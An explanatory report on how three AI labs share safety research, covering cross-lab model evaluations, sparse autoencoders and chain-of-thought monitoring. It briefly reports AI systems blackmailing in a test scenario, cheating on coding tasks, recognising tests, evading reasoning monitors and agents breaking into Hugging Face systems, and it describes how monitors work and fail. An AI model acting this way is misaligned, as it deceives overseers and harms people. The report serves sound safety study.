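Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In its largest test, a version of Claude acted as an auditor, inventing situations and playing the user. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. The main scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

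Bowman and colleagues found no model severely misaligned. OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better, so the Claude judge was evidently not just favoring Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In a fictional scenario designed to elicit blackmail, o3 resorted to it 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%, though Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models.

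OpenAI (2025) ran tests of four kinds on the two Claude models:

- Conflicting instructions: the Claude models were the best at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3.
- Jailbreaks: they resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- Invented facts: they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often, but made up more.
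- Scheming: Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of deceptive behaviour.

Neither company treated the results as a precise ranking. Anthropic ran the OpenAI models in software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. Some tests instead favored the other company's models. OpenAI's staff had found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so Claude's good results on them are not surprising.

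The exercise also offers a rare comparison of the two labs' private work. OpenAI found that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research agenda. The unfamiliar ones covered odder behaviour, such as models reporting wrongdoing to outsiders or drifting into spiritual language in long conversations. The labs had built their tests separately but mostly worried about the same things, which suggests that isolation had not made their research very different. However, both had read the same public research, and each chose which tests to run.

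When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, neither learned how the other trained its models. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, and it couldn't test GPT-5, which was not yet available. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They thought it more practical to release the tests for anyone to use.

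### Which information matters for herding?

How isolated the labs are depends on what kind of information is at stake:

| Information | Main ways it reaches other labs | How freely it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and open models | Public release | Immediately after release |
| Finished positive results | Papers and blogs | Fairly quickly, apart from embargoed papers |
| Behaviour of public models | Rivals can run their own tests | Quickly, but without the private reasoning |
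| Broad research priorities | Strategy documents and job advertisements | Quickly, but with few details |
| Failed attempts | Occasional posts, and people who change jobs | Slowly and incompletely |
| Training details | A few papers, and people who change jobs | Mostly not at all |
| Detailed plans and private doubts | Informal conversations | Rarely, as far as outsiders can tell |

Google DeepMind, however, has published some of its failures. It released an analysis of why simple filters on Gemini's training data fail to make the model safer, which also reveals something about the training. It also published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

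Because the labs rarely share failures, they have some protection from the herding in Zollman's simulations, where a run of unlucky results can turn everyone against a good method. But a lab may also waste a year on something another lab already knows doesn't work.

The labs are much less protected from following one another towards a method that looks better than it is. Suppose they run 100 experiments with a new method, and 30 succeed. If they publish all 30 successes but only 14 of the 70 failures, the method appears to work 68% of the time, when the real figure is 30%. Readers who know that labs hide failures can allow for this, but they have to guess how many are hidden.

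Labs also see each other's choices but not the reasons for them, which is how information cascades start. Amodei says he deliberately encourages imitation by asking people who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well spread good habits, but a rival learns only that the practice attracts recruits, which isn't evidence that it makes models safer.

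The current mix of openness and secrecy therefore makes it easy for the labs to adopt the same idea but hard for them to learn collectively that it was a mistake. Transient diversity instead requires that the labs be slow to copy early successes and that everyone eventually learn about failures, so that the labs abandon bad methods.

Each lab's published results and tools reach the other two. Anthropic and OpenAI also exchanged test results before publication, but only in the summer of 2025. Unpublished failures and training details probably spread most dependably when researchers change jobs. The three labs' talks in 2026 may also have given them a way to share plans, but little is known about what they discussed.

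## Why did all three labs adopt the same interpretability tool and then part ways?

In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all trained very large sparse autoencoders on their own language models. In 2025, DeepMind published evidence that sparse autoencoders did poorly on a practical task, and the three labs' interpretability research has since diverged. Much of this work is public, so readers can check what each lab knew when it made its choices.

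### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a word, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, for example one for each neuron in a layer. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The probable cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few concepts are active at once.

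A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's activity as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Each entry in the longer list is the strength of a feature, a pattern of activity that researchers hope corresponds to one concept. Training minimises this loss:

loss = squared error in the rebuilt activity + λ × total strength of the active features

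The error term keeps the features faithful to the model, and the strength term keeps most of them inactive. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Suppose λ is 1 and a feature's true strength is 3. Recording it as 3 gives no error but a penalty of 3. Recording it as 2.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5, for a total loss of 2.75, the lowest possible. For a feature with a true strength of 0.4, the best value is zero, which gives a loss of 0.16, compared with 0.4 for recording the true strength. The penalty removes weak features, as intended, but it also makes strong ones look weaker than they are.

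Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature was active, and 98% of those where it was strongly active. When they removed the feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They also found a very similar feature when they trained an autoencoder on a second model that had started from different random weights.

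Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. This is its main attraction for safety research, because it might find something nobody thought to test for. It also means researchers have no set of correct answers to check the features against.

### From one public idea to three large projects

Anthropic researchers publicly suggested this kind of approach in 2022, as one of three ways to deal with superposition. Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who worked outside the three labs, soon reported early results with sparse autoencoders. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on Sharkey's work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and scored their features with a method OpenAI had published. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed a few weeks later. They describe Cunningham's project as a parallel investigation and credit Sharkey's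 group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still trying several approaches.

So at least two groups developed the tool separately, but both started from the same public paper. The work in 2024 was closer to open copying. In April, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a progress update in a format inspired by Anthropic's monthly ones, and one of its two main goals was to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models.

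In May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported autoencoders with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

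OpenAI followed in June with 16 million features for GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's 2023 design as their baseline and compared their own design with one from DeepMind. They thanked Bricken for comments on an earlier draft and researchers at both rival labs for discussions, so the labs were evidently in contact about this work before OpenAI published it.

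In August 2024, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) released DeepMind's autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. The project used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3. The paper cited work from both Anthropic and OpenAI and pointed out that outsiders would struggle to build on autoencoders for private models.

| Lab | Model studied | Features | What outsiders received |
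|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million in one autoencoder, about 65% of them never active in a large sample | Examples of features, without the model's size |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16 million in one autoencoder, 7% of them inactive | Code, a feature viewer and autoencoders for the much smaller GPT-2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | More than 30 million across over 400 autoencoders, with some overlap | The autoencoders themselves |

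The labs even worked on the same flaw, a penalty that makes strong features look weak. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, DeepMind's Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) separated deciding which features are active from estimating how strong they are. They thanked Glen Taggart, who had found in parallel that a similar method helped. OpenAI's design dropped the penalty and kept only a fixed number of the strongest features. DeepMind then switched to a design with a separate cut-off for each feature, which performed slightly better still.

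All these improvements were measured by how accurate the reconstruction was for a given number of active features. Google DeepMind's team later regretted this, writing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025) that they had made significant tactical errors in 2024. In the six months after Anthropic's first paper, they had learned little about whether the features were good enough to be useful.

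This looks a lot like the herding that Zollman's simulations produce when researchers see each other's promising results. The labs were commercial rivals, but an encouraging result from one helped draw the others into the same research within a year. However, Sharkey, Cunningham and Taggart reached similar ideas outside the labs, so contact between the labs can't be the whole explanation. The labs might have ended up with similar tools even if they had shared less.

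### DeepMind's practical test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported trying to use sparse autoencoders for a task that mattered outside interpretability research. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model, even when the user had disguised them with a jailbreak.

Their baseline was a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect examples of harmful and harmless requests, record the model's internal activity on each as numbers, and find the weighted sum of those numbers that best separates the two groups. A probe adds little computation because it reuses numbers the model already calculates, but it may rely on accidental differences between the examples.

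Smith and colleagues expected features to do better here. If one feature meant "danger" and another meant "violence", a detector that used only a few such features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

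The score runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a detector that ranks every harmful request above every harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar requests and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A detector based on a single feature did much worse and could not fit the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features handled familiar requests well but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

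Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activity that the autoencoders rebuilt. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activity for familiar requests, and about 0.05 lower for unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders had evidently lost information that helped with unfamiliar requests.

The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated the harmful and harmless examples well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the flaw, which made the comparison a little unfair to the autoencoders, since the linear probe would otherwise have learned to rely on question marks.

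Other studies also gave reasons to doubt sparse autoencoders, which matters because a single task on one family of models would be thin evidence for abandoning a method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match several of the technique's apparent successes. Two of the paper's co-authors were from DeepMind. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their conclusions had become substantially more negative since an earlier post on the work. Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' poor results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. They thought a real breakthrough in interpretability would have produced more clear wins by then.

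Smith and colleagues report some contrary evidence from Anthropic, whose researchers had tested detectors for dangerous biology requests and found a slight advantage for features. Anthropic's detector used each feature's highest value anywhere in the request, which helped it detect clues scattered through the text. DeepMind found little benefit from this method in its own task, perhaps because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the request.

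DeepMind's team responded by giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, without ruling out a return to them. In its new approach, "pragmatic interpretability", the team starts from a problem that matters for safety and picks a task on today's models that gives measurable feedback. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its reasoning. They can still do exploratory work, but the team aims to look for such a task after about two weeks.

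Probes were one of the first products of this change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) thanks a separate Google team that added probes to deployed versions of Gemini. Shah and Farquhar say the probes help prevent misuse, and that installing them was complicated because they affect so much of Google's infrastructure. The interpretability team also investigates suspicious behaviour. In one case, a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself had in fact been confused by ambiguous instructions.

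DeepMind still makes some sparse autoencoders. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes its Gemma Scope 2 tools, which cover models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team seems to consider sparse autoencoders worth supplying to other researchers, even though it no longer spends much of its own time on them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

Anthropic published its work on circuit tracing in the same month as DeepMind's negative results. Sparse autoencoders describe a model's activity at one point, while circuit tracing follows how features influence each other as the model produces an answer. It relies on transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a part of the model from its input. Using this method, Anthropic found that Claude could choose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it.

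Smith and colleagues had named transcoders among the methods they no longer expected to transform the field. Anthropic could hardly have changed a finished project in response, so the timing alone doesn't show that it rejected DeepMind's conclusion, and its later choices are better evidence of whether it did.

Some of the work on Anthropic's list of alignment research trains language models to explain what is happening inside a model. Activation Oracles, from December 2025, answer questions about a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Introspection adapters followed in April 2026 and train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning.

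*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) applied the autoencoder idea to text. Its method turns a model's internal activity into a written description, then tries to rebuild the activity from that description. The intermediate step is therefore already in English, whereas a sparse autoencoder reduces the activity to a few features that someone must then interpret.

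*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that these descriptions suggested Claude took 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark to be a test, compared with under 1% of conversations with real users. AI agents given the method also did better than baselines at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But a description can contain false statements even when it is fluent and the activity can be rebuilt accurately from it.

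OpenAI instead tried training models that would be easier to interpret. In November 2025, Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers described small language models they had trained with most internal connections set to zero. Each neuron in these models affects only a few others, so people can trace a simple computation by hand. Sparser connections made the models easier to understand but less capable, and the researchers had trouble scaling the method up. OpenAI was also still using sparse autoencoders. Earlier that year, its researchers had used one to find features in GPT-4o that made it misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

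Bricken and colleagues had tried a related idea at Anthropic in 2023 and given it up. They forced a model's neurons to be mostly inactive, but the remaining active neurons still mixed concepts. To explain why, they consider a single on-off neuron and four situations, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the model's average prediction error is (3/4) × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two concepts. This argument doesn't directly rule out OpenAI's models, which have few connections rather than few active neurons, but it shows that OpenAI was working in an area Anthropic had publicly judged unpromising.

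The labs' work overlaps more than a list of their projects suggests. Anthropic showed in 2024 that simple probes could catch models with hidden harmful behaviour, and in 2025 it compared ways to use a model's internals for monitoring that takes less compute. Its audits of deliberately faulty models are also the kind of measurable task that DeepMind recommends. The labs differ mainly in how much they still invest in general tools for reading a model's internals.

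### Is full understanding still worth pursuing?

The most ambitious aim of interpretability is to reverse-engineer a model almost completely. Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, the leader of DeepMind's interpretability team, in 2025 and summarised him as thinking this aim is "probably dead".

Results from sparse autoencoders support that pessimism. When Gao and colleagues replaced part of GPT-4's activity with their autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. DeepMind's team sees no sign that such errors will disappear. Models have also become harder to study because they now write long chains of reasoning and use other software. A complete account of how a model processes one word would explain only a small part of what it does over several hours.

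Some people still favour ambitious research and object to how DeepMind measures progress. A critic in the forum discussion *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simple methods on every task, researchers will keep whatever wins and learn little about how models work. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another reader doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Someone else replies that most progress comes from modest improvements, so people who think such improvements can make AI safe enough should usually prefer them.

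The better argument for general tools is that a linear probe needs examples of what it should detect, and nobody has examples of a form of deception that hasn't been discovered yet. DeepMind accepts that sparse autoencoders are good at finding unexpected things, including a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Smith and colleagues also admit that it's very hard to tell a fundamental flaw in the method from a fixable one.

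It makes sense for a lab to keep funding general tools if it worries most about problems that nobody has anticipated. That isn't a reason to keep refining sparse autoencoders in particular, especially if progress is judged by the measure all three labs used in 2024. DeepMind's timescale also favours probes over trying to understand everything, because its team wants research to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five.

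### Could private results explain the split?

The three labs' research grew more similar while they were competing, then diverged after DeepMind published evidence against the method they shared. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working on general tools for understanding models. Because the evidence was public, they probably judged it differently rather than being unaware of it.

But DeepMind could publish only its own evidence, which came from a test on an open Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Its largest autoencoders for that model had about one million features, compared with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Perhaps features work better in larger models or with larger autoencoders, and Anthropic has unpublished results that show it. Anthropic's slightly positive result on biology requests is some evidence for this. Templeton and colleagues say they left out some details about Claude for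 competitive and safety reasons.

Anthropic's known experience with Claude gives this explanation little support. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened that recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Anthropic had therefore seen a simple method do at least as well as sparse autoencoders on its own model, on a problem it needed to solve. DeepMind uses this case as its main example of why simple methods deserve priority.

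Anthropic also had people who knew the negative evidence well. Subhash Kantamneni was a lead author on the paper that questioned whether sparse autoencoders were useful, and later on Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders. He and his colleagues still aimed to find things without being told what to look for, but they replaced the features with text. In its announcement, Anthropic said its researchers had learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders but that the output was still hard to interpret. This was a milder version of DeepMind's complaint, and Anthropic responded to it differently.

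Unpublished results may still account for part of the difference, particularly at OpenAI, which has explained its choices in less detail. Anthropic could test this by repeating DeepMind's harmful-request experiment on Claude with its largest sparse autoencoders and publishing the scores. If the autoencoders' features beat linear probes, unpublished results would become a much better explanation of why Anthropic persisted. DeepMind would also have a reason to reconsider, since Smith and colleagues said they might return to sparse autoencoders if the method's main problems were solved.

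DeepMind can already run a similar check on the newer method, natural language autoencoders. According to a forum post of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic has released the method's code and trained versions for popular open models. If DeepMind's researchers get equally good results on open models and still prefer probes, Anthropic's private data about Claude can't be the main reason the labs chose different methods.

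## Did open exchange bring the labs to agree on monitoring chains of thought?

The labs' work on interpretability began with a shared tool and then diverged, but their views on chain-of-thought monitoring converged. In early 2025 the three labs had different views on how far anyone could trust a model's written reasoning, and in July researchers from all of them signed a paper recommending that developers monitor it. They argued about the subject in public, so it is a good case for studying the effects of openness.

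### Where each lab started

OpenAI had a head start because it released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024. Pachocki writes that its researchers saw the potential of monitoring while developing such models, and he calls it OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked. The method depends on not rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself during training. A model rewarded only for its result gains nothing by keeping a bad plan out of its reasoning, but if developers also penalise bad plans there, the model may keep the plan and stop writing it down.

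OpenAI therefore tried not to train on the reasoning directly, and it hid the reasoning from o1-preview's users so that nobody would later feel obliged to make it presentable. Pachocki says a secondary reason for hiding it was to stop other companies from training their models on it. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that another model could catch OpenAI's o3-mini cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning. Monitoring the reasoning could work far better than monitoring only o3-mini's actions.

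Anthropic's researchers were more doubtful. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that reasoning models don't always put their reasoning into words accurately, which cast doubt on whether monitoring would reliably catch safety problems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) explains how such studies usually work. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C, and see whether the model changes its answer. If it does, they count the reasoning as faithful only if it mentions the hint:

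faithfulness = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers that the hint changed

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a test of this kind outside the three labs. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Chua and Evans found this promising, but someone who had to rely on a monitor might be more concerned about the 41% of cases in which R1 didn't describe the influence.

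Shah and Farquhar recall that the opinion they mostly heard at Google DeepMind was that written reasoning was unfaithful and therefore useless. METR also noticed people drawing this conclusion, and disputed it in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Shah and Farquhar's team thought that the reasoning was mostly unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model didn't need it. Similarly, a person can work out 6 × 7 in their head and then give any account of how they did it, but they need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and you can learn a lot from what they write down.

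Following a hint is an easy task in this sense, so Anthropic's finding and DeepMind's argument can both be correct. The labs disagreed mainly about which kind of task matters for safety.

### Why hard tasks should leave a written trace

The argument that hard tasks need written reasoning rests on the design of the transformer, which nearly all advanced language models use. A transformer processes each word through a fixed stack of layers, and information travels only upwards through the stack. To use a result from a high layer in a low one, the model has to write something down and read it back. A long calculation in which each step depends on the one before must therefore pass through the text.

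Suppose a model can do *d* dependent steps before it writes its next word, and a task needs *N* of them. It must then write intermediate results at least

N/d − 1 times, rounded up.

Google DeepMind's researchers call the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps its "opaque serial depth". If this depth, *d*, is 50, the model has to write at least nine intermediate results to complete a task with 500 steps, but it can complete a task with 40 steps without writing any.

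Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this argument shows only that some of the information the model uses is in the text. The incriminating part might be missing, or the model might use words in a way that people can't decode. But in practice, models learn from human writing and mostly reason in ordinary language. Some serious harms may also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work.

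DeepMind's researchers tested the argument by checking whether models could evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning, and found that the models struggled to do so. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites this result as evidence that hard enough tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

### The joint paper

The paper by Korbak and colleagues has 41 authors. Eleven were at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, and the rest came from organizations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. The two lead authors worked outside the three labs, and each lab had one of the three senior authors.

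Four of the five Anthropic signatories had also worked on the sceptical study from April. They could sign without retracting anything because the joint paper accepts that written reasoning is incomplete and recommends monitoring only alongside other methods. It also says monitoring could stop working if more reinforcement learning makes the reasoning drift away from readable English, if developers train the reasoning to look good, or if new designs let models reason without writing.

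Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. They also ask developers to publish the results with each model and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, if monitorability falls during training, a lab might go back to an earlier version of the model.

None of this binds the labs. Korbak and colleagues signed the paper as individuals, and they acknowledge that a lab might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in exchange for a much better-aligned model. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper observed that it created common knowledge but did not commit anyone to anything.

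Another commenter said that safety researchers had once favoured rewarding models for good reasoning steps instead of good results. All three labs had published arguments for this approach, but it didn't last, as training on results turned out to work better. DeepMind's Rohin Shah replied that the idea had never had much support. He thought perhaps five to ten people at his company had held it for safety reasons, while many at OpenAI had wanted the opposite, to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Even so, the episode suggests that labs are unlikely to keep to a safety preference if it makes their models perform much worse.

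Researchers did not fully agree in 2025 either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), released on 15 July, the same day as the joint paper, argued that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model's explanations. Yoshua Bengio signed both papers, and one of the dissenting paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind. The two positions are compatible if you want a monitor to catch some bad plans but don't treat the reasoning as a full explanation.

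### Did the labs change what they do?

Shah and Farquhar believe their team helped bring about a "tentative industry consensus" that written reasoning is worth preserving. They are judging their own influence, so independent evidence would be useful.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adopted much of the joint paper's advice six months later. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers treat monitorability as a key safety feature and publish tests of it. It also recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training the reasoning to "look nice" and prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought.

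OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets for others to use. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had accidentally put training pressure on its models' reasoning. A company would have less reason to report this if it saw no need to avoid such pressure.

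The best independent evidence is an audit by Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They checked what the three labs had disclosed by mid-October 2026 on five subjects:

- outsiders' access to the raw reasoning and to details of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
- whether it reflects what the model actually computed
- how much harmful behaviour monitors catch
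- how much better monitors do with the reasoning than without it

All three labs fully disclosed the last of these and partly disclosed the other four. If a monitor catches 70% of harmful actions by watching behaviour and 90% when it can also read the reasoning, reading the reasoning adds 20 percentage points. The labs now agree on what to measure, but they use different tasks and definitions, so Davies and Bearman could not compare their scores directly.

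The labs did change their practice, though open exchange may not be the main cause. OpenAI was protecting its models' reasoning before the public debate of 2025. DeepMind's team prioritized experiments on monitoring because it expected to need them soon. Once all three labs were building models that reasoned in English, each had an obvious reason to read that reasoning, and might have done so without any joint paper.

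Exchange probably mattered more for how the labs interpreted the evidence. Anthropic's results could have persuaded others to give up on monitoring, but DeepMind's argument gave them a reason not to. The signatories also told each other that they thought the method was worth keeping. In simulations by Hallgren and colleagues, groups came to agree when they shared this kind of verdict, but not when they shared only technical predictions.

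The labs have shared much less of the underlying data. OpenAI hides raw reasoning from the public, and the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend disclosure because companies might tidy up reasoning that the public could read. Some secrecy therefore helps protect the monitoring method the labs agree on. Davies and Bearman suggest giving qualified outsiders access instead, as some developers did when they shared raw reasoning with METR for a pilot risk assessment.

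### The method weakens in 2026

In early 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* was still reassuring, since a model that can't reshape its reasoning will have trouble hiding anything in it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was much better at controlling its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words). Astra controlled its reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

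According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Tomek Korbak, a lead author on the joint paper who now works at OpenAI, says monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions still work reliably.

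Pachocki wrote that month that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, they can do more without writing anything, which means a larger *d* in the earlier formula.

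The other two labs have reported milder problems. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as finding Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, although the model's reasoning remained readable and informative. Anthropic found that, under the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version.

The press also reported that Astra uses a looped design, which passes the same text through some layers more than once. Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the earlier example, doubling *d* from 50 to 100 would cut the minimum number of written results from nine to four. There would still be something to monitor, but if *d* were 500, the model would not have to write down any results.

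OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability mainly to greater capability, not the new design. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions this explanation because monitorability fell further than past trends would suggest. If OpenAI is right, the other labs should see similar declines as their models improve. Google DeepMind's results don't quite fit this, since Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro did at the same length. However, each lab ran its own tests, so this comparison is weak evidence about the cause.

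### Was the agreement premature?

In Zollman's simulations, premature agreement is harmful because everyone stops testing the alternatives. But the labs kept other lines of research going and kept testing the method they had agreed on, and OpenAI found much of the decline in its own tests. The joint paper had also warned that models might do more of their reasoning without writing it down and learn to obscure the rest.

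Reading models' chains of thought has already been useful. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, OpenAI said its monitoring of their reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. Outside investigators relied heavily on the written reasoning to work out what the agents had done.

There's a better case that OpenAI has come to depend too much on chain-of-thought monitoring. Korbak says the method is a core part of the company's safety strategy and currently has no good substitute. OpenAI was also extending its monitoring as monitorability fell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, as it already did for internal use.

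Shared dependence also makes it more likely that the labs' safeguards will fail together. Suppose any one safeguard has a 20% chance of becoming useless within two years. If three labs each relied on a different one and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8% (0.2³), compared with 20% if they all relied on the same one. The real risk lies in between, because each lab has other defences.

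But variety isn't always an advantage here. A lab that experimented with models that reason without writing their reasoning down would make the field's approaches more diverse, but it could also start a race that ended monitoring everywhere. Davies and Bearman point out that a lab may hesitate to accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning unless it knows its competitors will too. The labs' agreement is still too loose to give that assurance. The Frontier Model Forum's preferences apply only when all else is equal, and OpenAI has said it won't accept a further decline beyond a limit, without saying what the limit is.

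People inside OpenAI disagree about how much to rely on the method, so someone's employer is a poor guide to their opinion of it. Joshua Achiam called it too brittle a basis for long-term safety. Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, called written reasoning the best current tool for both safety and interpretability.

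### What each lab would use instead

The labs differ more in their plans for replacing chain-of-thought monitoring than in their views of it. OpenAI wants to train monitors that can read both a model's written reasoning and its internal activity. Pachocki gives the example of training models to confess their shortcomings. OpenAI is also looking for ways to make models easier to monitor without teaching them to hide things.

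Google DeepMind expects to fall back on AI control, the second line of defence in its 2025 approach. Its researchers have worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring into the AI agents the company uses internally. They have also studied DiffusionGemma, an experimental text model, to learn how to judge the transparency of models whose reasoning is less visible.

Anthropic has published no single fallback plan, but its auditing methods and its tools for turning a model's internal activity into English don't require the model to write down its reasoning. It is still trying to improve monitors. In October 2025 its researchers found that models of the time could not reason about malicious tasks undetected when monitors checked their reasoning and outputs together. In May 2026 they released SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts that exploit the blind spots of current monitors.

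It's unclear whether any of these methods will be ready in time. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" predicted in September 2026 that monitors based on models' internals would at least match chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a signatory of the joint paper, thought they might do so only because chain-of-thought monitoring had lost nearly all its value.

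## Do research lines follow confidentiality or the people who lead them?

The three labs read each other's papers on interpretability and monitoring but still made some different choices. If those choices depend mainly on the people in charge, a line of research should move when its leader moves. Several well-known alignment researchers have changed labs, which allows a rough test.

The test is rough because researchers who change jobs take with them both their opinions and what they remember of their old lab's unpublished results. The most useful cases are therefore ones where the main results were already public.

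### Weak-to-strong generalization and Jan Leike
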